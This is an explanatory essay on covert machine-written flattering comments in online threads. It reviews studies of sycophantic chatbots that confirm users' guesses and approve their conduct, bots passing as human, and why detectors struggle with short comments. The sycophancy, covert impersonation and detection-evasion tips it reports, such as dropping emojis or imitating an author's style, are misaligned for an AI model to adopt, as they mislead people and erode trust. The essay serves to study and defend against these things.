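A flattering comment can affect everyone who opens the thread, even if it gets no reply. Both the poster and other readers may take agreement from one or more strangers as a sign that the post is right.

### False consensus

Agreement counts as evidence only if people are more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. Suppose a typical commenter agrees with a true claim 60% of the time and with a false one 40% of the time. Each agreeing comment then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. (The odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.) If five people agree independently, the odds rise by a factor of

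1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6.

A reader who began at 50% should now be about 88% sure.

If one operator posted all five comments and would have agreed with the post whatever it claimed, the comments were just as likely to appear if the claim was false. They therefore multiply the odds by 1, and the reader's estimate that the claim is true should stay at 50%. If the operator had read the post and honestly agreed, the five comments together would count as one person's opinion and raise the estimate to 60%. The same calculation applies to praise, where the claim is "this essay is good".

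Readers usually can't see who is behind a comment, and they may not adjust properly for false agreement even when they have the chance. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement behind it was false as when it came from independent primary sources. Comment threads give readers even less information, since commenters seldom explain where their opinions come from.

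A single fake vote can also attract real ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013) on a news-discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Each comment started with an upvote, a downvote or neither, chosen at random. UPI (2013) reports that the first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. This increase is relative, so a 5% chance of an upvote would become 6.6%. By the end, the ratings of comments given a fake upvote averaged 25% higher.

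Fake downvotes, by contrast, had little net effect because the first people to see them were also more likely than usual to upvote the comment. Readers apparently checked unfair criticism more carefully than unearned approval. If they treat written comments the same way, an operator who posts false praise will meet less resistance than one who posts false criticism. But unlike an anonymous vote, a compliment has wording that can reveal it as fake. The herding also varied by topic.

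Some flattering comments appear to add evidence. The ones Parfenov described on dev.to often included an anecdote that supported the article, which the article's author might reasonably count as another case in its favor. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens when evidence is chosen to fit what a person already believes.

In their model, someone sees some initial data, *d*₀, settles on a guess and tells a chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example, *d*₁, that it picked to suit the guess. The person mistakes it for independent evidence and updates their beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability. For any explanation *h*, the average result across many such people is

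average of P(*h* given *d*₀ and *d*₁) = P(*h* given *d*₀).

As a group, they are no closer to the truth than before. Each of them, however, tends to become surer of their own guess.

A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose two explanations, A and B, seem equally likely at first, so half the people guess A and half guess B. One kind of example turns up 60% of the time if A is true and 40% of the time if B is true, and the other kind does the reverse. If the chatbot chooses examples as though each person's guess were correct, then after one example, people who guessed A are on average 52% sure of A, and people who guessed B are on average 52% sure of B. The average belief in A across the whole group is still 50%, whichever explanation is right. Further examples push the two halves further apart.

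Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another sequence.

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
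|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the chatbot (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

All the sequences in the first three rows satisfied the rule, so the confirming ones misled people without containing anything false. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" and saw 8-10-12 had no reason to reconsider. The drop in confidence among people shown random numbers is less certain than it looks, because 16.1% of them left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those shown confirming sequences.

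A fifth version of the chatbot, the closest to a flatterer, was told to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, with no guidance on which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate for the ordinary chatbot, though with roughly 100 people in each group the gap could be due to chance. Compliments alone did not seem to make people worse at the puzzle. For comment threads, this suggests that an invented anecdote supporting the post is more misleading than a comment that just says "brilliant post". Anyone in a thread can also post a counterexample, a safeguard the puzzle lacked.

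Evidence from real discussions is much weaker. *Speaking like Humans, Spreading like Machines* (2025) used three years of Weibo data, including discussion of the Russia-Ukraine war, to compare ordinary bots with bots that post AI-generated text. It links the AI-text bots to more uniform emotion and a narrower range of topics. But these bots were steering opinion rather than complimenting posters, and their operators may have preferred discussions that were already one-sided.

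### Thinner conversation

A comment that only agrees leaves the poster with little to say except thanks. If such comments take up much of a thread, people could discuss less even while exchanging more messages.

The largest study of bots and conversation covers almost 70 million Reddit posts. John Lalor, Nicholas Berente and Hani Safadi examined communities where bots became more active between 2005 and 2019. *Bots increase online user engagement but stifle meaningful discussion, study shows* (Roddel, 2025) describes the two kinds of bots they considered. "Reflexive" bots post content. WikiTextBot, for example, answered any post containing a Wikipedia link with a summary of the page. "Supervisory" bots enforce a community's rules, for example by deleting posts.

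As reflexive bots became more active, people interacted with a wider variety of people, but more often through single posts and less through back-and-forth exchanges. The researchers describe this as a fall in direct reciprocity, where B answers A after A has answered B, and a rise in generalized reciprocity, where B goes on to answer someone else. Supervisory bots made the people who had previously set and enforced a community's norms less central to it.

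"Stifle meaningful discussion" is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The study measured who replied to whom, which doesn't show whether a discussion was meaningful, since a long exchange can be a quarrel and a single reply can be exactly what someone needed. *The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities*, an earlier conference version by Safadi, Lalor and Berente, reported that reflexive bots increased the "depth of discourse". That is hard to reconcile with the later summary, unless depth meant something other than back-and-forth exchange.

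These bots also predate the language models behind today's comments. WikiTextBot followed a fixed rule and did not praise anyone. A covert bot looks like another reader, so a poster may well answer it. If the bot replies, the thread would look livelier if measured by the number of replies, even though only one person is taking part in the exchange. The extra comments that Weibo's CommentRobot attracted may overstate discussion between people in the same way.

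*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) used current technology and controlled who had it. The researchers put 680 Americans into groups of five on a purpose-built discussion site. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. The others had one of four tools: a chatbot to consult, ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

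Every tool made comments longer and led to more "dislike" reactions. Comments from people with the chatbot averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 in groups without AI. Participants rated the comments as less informative and lower in quality if their group had the chatbot or the conversation starters. Møller and colleagues conclude that AI text also worsened the human conversation that followed it.

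The ready-made replies are the most relevant tool here because they came in agreeing, neutral and disagreeing versions. People chose the agreeing version 48.6% of the time and the disagreeing one 21.4% of the time. They chose agreement 51.3% of the time for universal basic income and 43.3% for cats and dogs, so they chose it most often on the topic where they probably disagreed most. If everyone in a thread used such a tool, the thread would understate the disagreement among its members, even though no operator had planned it.

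Ready-made replies, the most agreeable tool, may have pleased the people who received them, which fits the older research on flattery. These replies drew more "love" reactions, and people rated the replies to their own comments slightly higher than in groups without AI, though the evidence for that increase was weak. With the other three tools, they rated those replies lower. But the participants were strangers who talked for half an hour and had no reputation or income at stake.

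### Effects on the person flattered

The best evidence that a few compliments from a machine might be harmful comes from private chats in which people discussed their own behavior.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from r/AmITheAsshole, where Reddit users had blamed the poster. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the Reddit users, then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they had been. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

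After the approving replies, participants felt surer they were right and were less willing to apologize or make amends. In the live chats, their belief that they were right was 25% higher than in the critical group, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts. People apologized or admitted fault in 75% of their messages after reading a critical reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

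One of the experiments with imagined conflicts, which had 801 participants, most closely resembles reading a covert AI comment. An AI wrote every reply, but Cheng and colleagues told half of the participants that a person had written it and told the other half the truth. Approval made people feel 43% more in the right than criticism did, and who they thought had written the reply made no significant difference to this effect. Participants trusted the reply more, and were more willing to seek advice from the same source again, if they believed a person had written it. An operator who hides the automation may therefore gain goodwill toward the account, even if hiding it doesn't make the approval more persuasive.

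The comparison exaggerates the effect of approval alone, because approval was always compared with disapproval. Some of the gap must come from criticism making people reconsider. Cheng and colleagues also tried neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot for comparison, one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or see the other side less well, than a neutral conversation did. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so the two teams' results don't contradict each other, but the contrast suggests that the lack of criticism explains a good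 part of Cheng and colleagues' result.

Ibrahim and colleagues focused mainly on people's other relationships. They had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then imagine taking it to a friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make themselves understood and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

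In a later three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those assigned a chatbot talked to it every other day about subjects such as relationships and habits. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a random person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a random person with the sycophantic one about 56% of the time. People with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others.

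Neither set of results transfers directly to public threads. The participants had asked for advice about their own lives and received either a fairly long reply or weeks of conversation. A flattering comment is usually a sentence or two that nobody requested. Cheng and colleagues' participants also heard from only one source, whereas a compliment under a public post may appear next to an objection from someone who noticed a mistake in the post.

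The result on human relationships is especially hard to apply to covert flattery. In the three-week experiment, the sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between how well people felt understood by other humans and by the chatbot, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. People who receive covert flattery think other people wrote it, so they don't compare humans with a machine. They might instead compare attentive strangers who comment on their posts with friends who never do, which would be a similar harm, but this is only a guess so far.

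### Suspicion of real people

Once readers know that some praise is automated, they may start to doubt all of it. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for people who support each other with mental-health problems online, calls this "authorship spillover". One participant worried that people would think, "Oh, they're not actually reading my post". The participants were predicting a loss of trust, not reporting one. They expected doubt about who wrote a comment to extend to people who never used the tool, and better-written comments would not fix that.

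Experiments support part of this prediction. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy question in a messaging app. Some could use "smart replies", short responses suggested by Google's software, and their partners could not tell which messages were smart replies. Afterward, the more people believed their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative they considered that partner and the less warmth they felt toward them, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's actual use.

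Suspicion correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), which accounted for about 5% of the variation in suspicion. Actual use made people rate their partner as more cooperative, while suspected use went with lower ratings. The finding about actual use is firmer because the researchers decided at random who could use smart replies. Suspicion was not randomly assigned, and some participants may have blamed software because they already found their partner cold.

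In Møller and colleagues' study, participants in groups without AI still suspected 13.8% of the others of using it. In groups with an AI tool, they suspected between 37.7% and 43.6%. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, cites earlier work on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust apparently AI-written text less if they believe it is mixed with human text. Most comment threads now contain both.

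A little suspicion can cost honest commenters a great deal. Take the five agreeing comments from earlier, and suppose that the reader sees a 10% chance that one operator is behind all of them and would have agreed regardless. Five independent people would all agree only about 8% of the time if the claim is true and 1% if it is false, so unanimity is itself a reason to suspect the operator. The odds now rise by a factor of only

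(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4⁵) ≈ 1.6.

Even if all five commenters were real and meant what they wrote, the reader goes from 50% sure to only 61%, instead of 88%. The loss would be smaller where people who disagree tend to keep quiet, because genuine threads there often look unanimous too.

Readers suspect some users more than others. For *You are a Bot!* (2023), Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner collected English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 and identified more than nine million in which one user accused another of being a bot. They found that people mainly used the word to deny that an opponent was human, so an accusation is poor evidence of automation. Accusations became much more common around 2017, well before ChatGPT, and language models have since made them more plausible.

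Assenmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues in which experienced Twitter users were more likely to take an account for a bot if its political views opposed their own. Less experienced users showed no such bias. If the bias extends to ordinary comments, experienced posters are less likely to suspect a bot that flatters them and more likely to suspect a real person who criticizes them.

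Some people's writing style also puts them at greater risk of being falsely accused of using AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic university professor who was wrongly accused of using AI to write emails. An autistic student, falsely accused by her professor, thought her "formulaic" style might be the reason. These individual reports don't show how often this happens. But a commenter who writes formally and politely could easily face the same accusation, and has no simple way to disprove it.

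Machine-generated flattery also burdens communities. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites interviews showing that moderators who restrict AI text must judge individual posts from context and rules of thumb, which takes a lot of time. Posters who lose patience can limit who may reply or turn comments off, but that shuts out real readers as well as bots. It is unclear how many have done so because of automated praise.

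There is no sign yet that people in general are asking strangers for help less often. Ibrahim and Zaki found that requests for information on Reddit did not decline after ChatGPT's release. Reddit has relatively few machine comments by most estimates, so this is weak evidence about LinkedIn. People can also keep asking questions while believing fewer of the answers.

### When a kind comment helps

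Many posts get no response, and a warm automated comment may be better for a newcomer than silence. Some of the same experiments support this. Møller and colleagues' conversation starters made a comment more likely to get a reply and spread participation more evenly within the group, although people thought less of the comments. In Hohenstein and colleagues' experiment, people whose partners used more smart replies wrote more positively, even in messages they composed without help.

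Sycophantic chatbots can also be comforting. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt a sycophantic chatbot gave them more emotional support and recognized their strengths more than a neutral one did. When 500 people tried a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The people who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best.

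However, three weeks of this support did no more than the neutral chatbot to make people feel understood by other people. A newcomer to a forum probably wants other members to notice them, and an automated compliment helps with that only if it draws some of those members into the thread. Another reason for doubt is that praise did not get inexperienced users to post more in the Reddit experiment with awards and compliments.

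The argument is also stronger for writing aids and disclosed bots than for covert bots. The people in Møller and colleagues' and Hohenstein and colleagues' experiments were actually taking part in the conversation and could respond to replies. A disclosed bot can welcome a newcomer without pretending that a member has read the post. Newcomers might value its welcome less, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did with replies labeled as AI, but they would not later discover that praise they thought came from a member was a bot's standard reply to everyone.

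## Whether people can spot flattering bots

In a 2026 game, players missed friendly bots more often than hostile ones. However, a company that sells security software backed the game, and in an older experiment people were best at spotting the cheerful bots.

### The Bot or Not game

Master's students in interaction design at Malmö University built the game *Bot or Not* with the cybersecurity company Surfshark. The player moderates a simulated comment section and has 120 seconds to find ten bot comments among human ones. The thread is about data centers, pineapple on pizza, immigration or women's rights.

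Surfshark published the first results in May 2026, from 710 visitors to an exhibition at Milan Design Week. Players won if they accused more bots than people, and 47% failed. On average, players found 58% of the bots, and 66% of their accusations were correct.

Whether being right in 66% of accusations is "barely better than chance", as PPC Land says, depends on the share of comments written by bots. If a thread had equal numbers of human and bot comments, random accusations would be right 50% of the time, so 66% would be a clear improvement. If it had twice as many bot comments as human ones, random accusations would be right about 67% of the time, so 66% would be no better than guessing.

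Players found 71% of the bots in the thread about data centers but only 49% in the one about women's rights. Surfshark suggests that emotional subjects make people worse at spotting bots. But each topic had different comments, so some of the bots may have been more convincing.

The game went online in June, and in September Surfshark reported results for 1,722 players. They recognized 40% of bot comments overall, according to Lrytas' *Žmonės nepastebi 60 proc. DI botų socialiniuose tinkluose* (2026), a Lithuanian news report. They recognized 50.2% of the negative bots, but only 38% of those that were positive, friendly and logical.

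| Bots found by | May round | September round |
|---|---|---|
| All players | 58% | 40% |
| X users | 68% | 49% |
| TikTok users | 61% | 38% |
| Facebook users | 47% | 39% |

People playing at home in September may have tried less hard than exhibition visitors, or the comments may have changed, so the lower rates don't show that people are getting worse at spotting bots. A different mix of X, TikTok and Facebook users can't fully explain the drop, because all three groups did worse. If the September total includes the May players, the other 1,012 players found about 27% of the bots.

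The gap between friendly and hostile bots is also hard to interpret. A player who couldn't tell bots from people at all, but who accused half of all hostile commenters and 38% of all friendly ones, would get almost exactly the September results. Testing whether friendliness disguises a bot would also require knowing how often players accused friendly and hostile people, but Lrytas reports rates by tone only for bots.

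A bot operator benefits if readers are less suspicious of friendly comments. But "positive, friendly and logical" comments include much more than flattery, such as a calm argument about data centers. The players were also reading other people's discussions, so none of the bots was praising them.

Surfshark has a commercial interest in people worrying about bots, and the players chose to take part. Nearly half of the players in the May round were in their twenties. Self-selection is a bigger problem for the overall rates than for the comparison between friendly and hostile bots, since any unusual skill among the players should have helped them spot both.

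### Two experiments from 2024

*AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agreeable personality helps a chatbot pass for human. At the University of Monterrey in Mexico, 102 students each had three five-minute text conversations. They knew that each partner could be a person or a machine, but all three were GPT-4o, with one instructed to be agreeable, one neutral and one disagreeable.

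The students took the agreeable version for a human 63.7% of the time, the neutral one 56.9% and the disagreeable one 52.0%. These differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.233). However, the test treated the 306 verdicts as if they came from 306 people, although each student gave three. A test that compared each student's verdicts with one another might have been more likely to detect a real difference.

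The students then chose which of the three had seemed most human. The agreeable version got 49 votes, the disagreeable one 30 and the neutral one 23. If the students had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 200 experiments. The agreeable version therefore had some advantage, but its agreeableness may not have been the reason. The versions also had different names and life stories, and León-Domínguez and colleagues had tried two agreeable versions in a pilot and kept the one that participants trusted more.

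By contrast, students in a second experiment were wrong 58% of the time about which accounts were bots, according to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*. In the experiment, described in *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024), 36 students discussed politics with 30 bots on a private copy of Mastodon, a social network similar to X. The students said which accounts they thought were bots after each of three four-day rounds.

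The students were right less than half the time, but the experiment differed from an ordinary site. Bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 replies in the data, or 85%, so anyone who assumed that most accounts belonged to people would have made many mistakes. The students were also playing assigned characters, using the same kind of instructions as the bots, which probably made the real people harder to recognize.

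The bots had ten personas, each running on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. The persona affected detection much more than the model did. The persona that participants most often identified as a bot was humorous and optimistic, with a "positive personality profile". One of the two they identified least often was a young woman interested in environmental politics, whose instructions said she could be aggressive.

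Surfshark found the opposite, but neither experiment isolates the effect of tone. The Notre Dame personas also differed in age, interests and writing style. And an optimistic account can be cheerful about the news without flattering the person it answers.

Developers have since replaced all the models in these two experiments, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. There is little sign that text from newer models is easier to recognize. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts written by humans and by machines, and their ratings of the two were almost the same. They became more accurate over the first 15 to 20 texts. After about 30, their accuracy fell and they increasingly called everything fake, so a blogger who checks a long list of comments in one sitting may start to reject comments from real readers.

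### What people look for

People often rely on style to judge whether a bot wrote a comment. The September players caught more than 60% of the bots that used a lot of emojis, but only 35% of those that wrote naturally. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), participants expected AI-generated tweets to be formal, neutral and generic, with correct grammar and too many emojis and hashtags. These expectations helped them spot tweets from an ordinary language model but misled them when the model had extra training to imitate social media posts. Operators can eliminate emojis without extra training by instructing the model not to use them.

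Other clues come from the account. Tekin, Gough and Toumazatos (2024), in *User Strategies for Social Bot Detection*, interviewed five students, who mentioned blurry profile photos and very basic usernames as well as odd language. Three students had encountered bots that asked, in comments on a post, to draw or paint them, much like the fake illustrators on AO3.

There is better evidence on what people do when they become suspicious. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analyzed 1.18 million checks that the public ran on Twitter accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. The checks used Botometer, a free service that estimates how likely an account is to be a bot. People were more likely to check an account when it was unusually active. On the day of a check, 16.2% of accounts were posting at least twice as much as normal, compared with 10.9% on other days.

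People who told Botometer that an account was a bot, or partly automated, typically cited its posting rate, political content or coordination with other accounts. An account that leaves a few compliments a day would give them none of these reasons. Letting an account age may be less useful to an operator, since the typical account that people checked was nearly four years old, about twice the age of the typical active account. But older accounts have had more time to be noticed, and the pattern may have changed because most of these checks predate the wide use of language models.

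Excessive friendliness can be a clue that a machine wrote a text. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people saw real Reddit conversations beside machine-written ones on the same topic and picked out the human conversation 61% of the time. About half of the 58 most successful participants said that tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor, had helped them. Another 19% mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement, and 14% said the machine text was too polite.

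These 58 people may have been more lucky than skilled. They qualified by getting at least 80% right, but each participant made only about six comparisons. Even if every participant had the same 61% chance of getting each comparison right, roughly a quarter of them, or about 50 people, would have reached 80%. The 58 people's answers are good evidence of what people notice, but weaker evidence of what works for spotting bots.

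The setup also made friendliness easier to notice, because a polite reply looks stranger next to a real Reddit argument than under a blog post, where readers have nothing to compare it with. A whole conversation of agreeable replies might also look odd when a single one would not. If so, longer conversations should have been easier to judge, but length made no significant difference overall.

### Why praise might escape notice

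One explanation for Surfshark's result is that an insult makes readers wonder who is behind the account and what they want, while a pleasant comment doesn't. People also have a motive to believe that praise is genuine, because a compliment from a machine wouldn't show that their post was good. No experiment described here tests this hypothesis on machine-written compliments.

*A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (2024) cites a finding by Ngo and colleagues that people are less likely to examine a political account that shares their position. Assenmacher and colleagues cite a finding by Wischnewski and colleagues that people are more willing to interact with bots that seem to share their politics. Both findings concern agreement, which may work differently from praise.

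León-Domínguez and colleagues suggest something similar for the person being praised. People who get on well with a pleasant stranger may prefer to think the stranger is human, because the friendliness then confirms that they themselves are likable. If the stranger is rude, deciding it is a machine protects their self-image. The researchers did not test this idea, and it fits only part of their data, because the disagreeable chatbot got more votes for seeming human than the neutral one.

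Greater suspicion of hostile comments could explain Surfshark's gap. The wish to believe a compliment can't, because nobody was complimenting the players. If both effects are real, friendly bots should have an even larger advantage with the people they praise than they had in the game.

### The person praised and the onlooker

People who use chatbots notice when the chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 in the Reddit community r/ChatGPT. Users recognized stock openings such as "Absolutely phenomenal question". Some presented a deliberately bad business idea to see whether ChatGPT would object, or compared its answer with another model's. Others noticed that ChatGPT changed its position when they reworded the question.

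About 10% of the discussion was positive about the flattery and about 9% was negative, by the researchers' rough count based on lists of emotional words. Some people going through a difficult time welcomed the reassurance. One user had learned to skip past the compliments to the content.

These users knew they were talking to a machine and only had to decide whether its praise meant anything. A poster also has to work out whether a person or a bot wrote the comment, usually from a single example. The study also can't show how many people never notice flattery, because it covered only posts that discussed it.

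Posters have some advantages over other readers in spotting bots. They know what they meant and where the post is weak, so they can tell when a comment praises a point they never made. They can also ask the commenter a question. The five students in Tekin and colleagues' study felt more confident about recognizing a bot that was interacting with them, partly because they could get it to respond.

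*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which 1,095 people read short extracts from the Notre Dame discussions and judged which replies came from bots. They were right 42% of the time, the same rate as the students who had taken part in the discussions. The students had judged whole accounts after days of discussion, while the onlookers judged single replies. Still, the chance to interact didn't give the students an obvious advantage.

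Neither group was judging compliments on its own work. An onlooker knows less about the post than the poster does, but has less reason to hope that the praise is sincere, and either difference could matter more. Researchers could test this by showing posters and strangers the same mix of human and machine-written compliments. Posters should accept more of both kinds as human if wishful thinking is the main influence, but should be better than strangers at telling the two apart if knowing the post helps more.

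A poster can already adapt the test with the bad business idea by replying to a flattering comment with a claim that contradicts the post. A commenter who praises that claim too probably wasn't following the argument, though a polite person might also let the contradiction pass. However, a reply may be what the bot's operator wanted.

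## Whether software can detect short machine comments

Detectors can often recognize machine-written text from a few hundred words. Most flattering comments are far shorter, and a single flag on a 20-word comment is weak evidence that a machine wrote it. Software does better when it combines many comments by the same account, though this is probably harder than the best published results suggest.

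### How a detector scores a text

A language model writes one token at a time and tends to choose tokens to which it assigns a high probability. People choose words to say what they mean, so they use improbable ones more often. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to detect machine-written text.

Fast-DetectGPT runs a text through a language model, which doesn't have to be the one suspected of writing it. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the text's log-probability, log p(x). The software then returns to each position, keeps the earlier words as they were, and draws other tokens that the model might have put there. Doing this 10,000 times produces 10,000 sets of alternatives, whose log-probabilities have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The score is

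(log p(x) − μ) ÷ σ.

A score of 3 means the writer's words were three standard deviations more probable than the average alternative. In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine-written passages typically scored about 3 and human ones about 0. A cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written stories caught 87% of those written by ChatGPT.

Compliments probably contain little that a detector like Fast-DetectGPT can use. Nearly any writer would put "me" after "This really resonated with", so the word doesn't help to separate people from machines. A detail repeated from the post could even mislead the detector, because Fast-DetectGPT scores the comment alone. A mention of the Knicks may look like the kind of surprising choice that people make, even when the post is about the Knicks.

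### Why 20 words are too few

Each token adds a little evidence. If the tokens are independent, the gap between log p(x) and μ grows in proportion to their number, but σ grows only with the square root of that number. The score therefore grows with the square root of the length. Suppose that machine passages of 200 words score 3 on average. Machine comments of 20 words would then average

3 × √(20 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.95.

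Suppose also that human texts average 0 and that the scores of both kinds of text have a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would catch 75% of the 200-word machine passages but only 8% of the 20-word machine comments. To catch 80% of the machine comments, the detector would have to flag 46% of the human comments.

Messages from real discussions are even harder to classify. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and the messaging app Telegram. They had two models write replacements, imitating each user at the same point in the same discussion and at about the same length. They then measured how often a detector gave a random machine message a higher score than a random human one. Guessing would give 50%. For messages of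 50 to 150 characters, which include most 20-word comments, Fast-DetectGPT scored 67%, compared with the roughly 75% implied by the calculation above. It scored 62% on shorter messages and 78% on longer ones.

Short messages do contain evidence that a trained detector can use, though. The same team trained a detector on part of its dataset and tested it on other users. It ranked the machine message higher than the human one 92% of the time for messages under 50 characters, and 98% for those of 50 to 150 characters. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports similar success on scientific texts cut to 125 characters.

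Detectors perform worse on text from unfamiliar sources. On single tweets from fox8, a network of fake accounts that researchers found in 2023, Trokhymovych and colleagues' trained detector fell to 71%, and Fast-DetectGPT to 54%. A site that wants to catch flattering comments usually has this problem, because it doesn't know which model an operator uses or what instructions the operator gave the model.

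*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that a detector whose cutoff was chosen on long texts may wrongly flag many more short human texts, because the scores of human texts can spread more widely as the texts get shorter. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a detector at its ordinary cutoff flagged 26.9% of 50-word Kazakh excerpts written by people. Choosing the cutoff on human texts of the same length reduced this to 1.5%, and the detector still caught 79.4% of the machine excerpts. *How Short Is Too Short?* also proposes that the software return "not enough text" when it can't meet a target for accuracy, which would happen with many flattering comments.

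Commercial detectors have done better in independent tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by Jabarian and Imas, compared three of them and one free detector on texts ranging from under 50 words to about 1,000. According to The Decoder, Pangram's error rates on short texts generally stayed below 1%, while its rivals GPTZero and OriginalityAI performed poorly on the shortest samples. The shortest samples included restaurant reviews, which are a reasonable stand-in for comments.

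Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three products on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19, The Decoder reports. But the detectors missed far more machine text when the model had imitated a particular author's style.

Zero mistakes in 495 is a good result, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, so the result can't confirm the company's figure of one in 10,000. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives rates that vary with the kind of writing, from 0.01% for questions and answers on social media to 0.23% for recipes. These rates may not apply to two-line thank-you comments, which are a different kind of writing.

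### The Computational Turing Test

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test of short replies, and its results are among the more encouraging for detection. The researchers had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, with each reply imitating a particular user. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies, then tested it on replies it had not seen.

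The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. When the researchers tried to make the replies more human-like, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

Low toxicity, meaning little rude or hostile language, was one of the main signs that a machine had written a reply. Emotional tone was another, and it often still differed from that of people after attempts to improve the replies. The models also differed from people in how much affectionate and optimistic language they used.

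Comments from instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests and give helpful answers, were easier to detect than comments from base models, which lack this training. Commenting tools mostly use instruction-tuned models, so the training that makes their comments agreeable may also make them easier to detect.

But an agreeable tone is stronger evidence of machine writing in some places than in others. Pagan and colleagues took their Reddit messages from r/politics, where a gentle reply stands out. Nearly all human comments on fan fiction or LinkedIn announcements are gentle too, so low toxicity would be a much weaker sign there.

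The classifier was also trained on replies from the models it was tested on, an advantage a site would lack. The results are limited evidence about the current frontier models that an operator can rent, because Pagan and colleagues tested none of these and most of their models were small. Their one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, was about as easy to detect as smaller ones. Trokhymovych and colleagues found the larger of their two models harder to detect, but the two came from different companies and differed in more than size.

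### When machine comments are rare

A detector that is 80% accurate on an even mix of human and machine replies is much less useful on a site where machine comments are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 comments are machine-written, and the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones. It would flag 160 of the 200 machine comments and 1,960 of the 9,800 human ones, so only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

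The first row of the table shows this case. The others change the share of machine comments or the quality of the detector.

| Machine share of comments | Machine comments caught | Human comments wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 20% | 160 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 2% | 79.4% | 1.5% | 159 | 147 |
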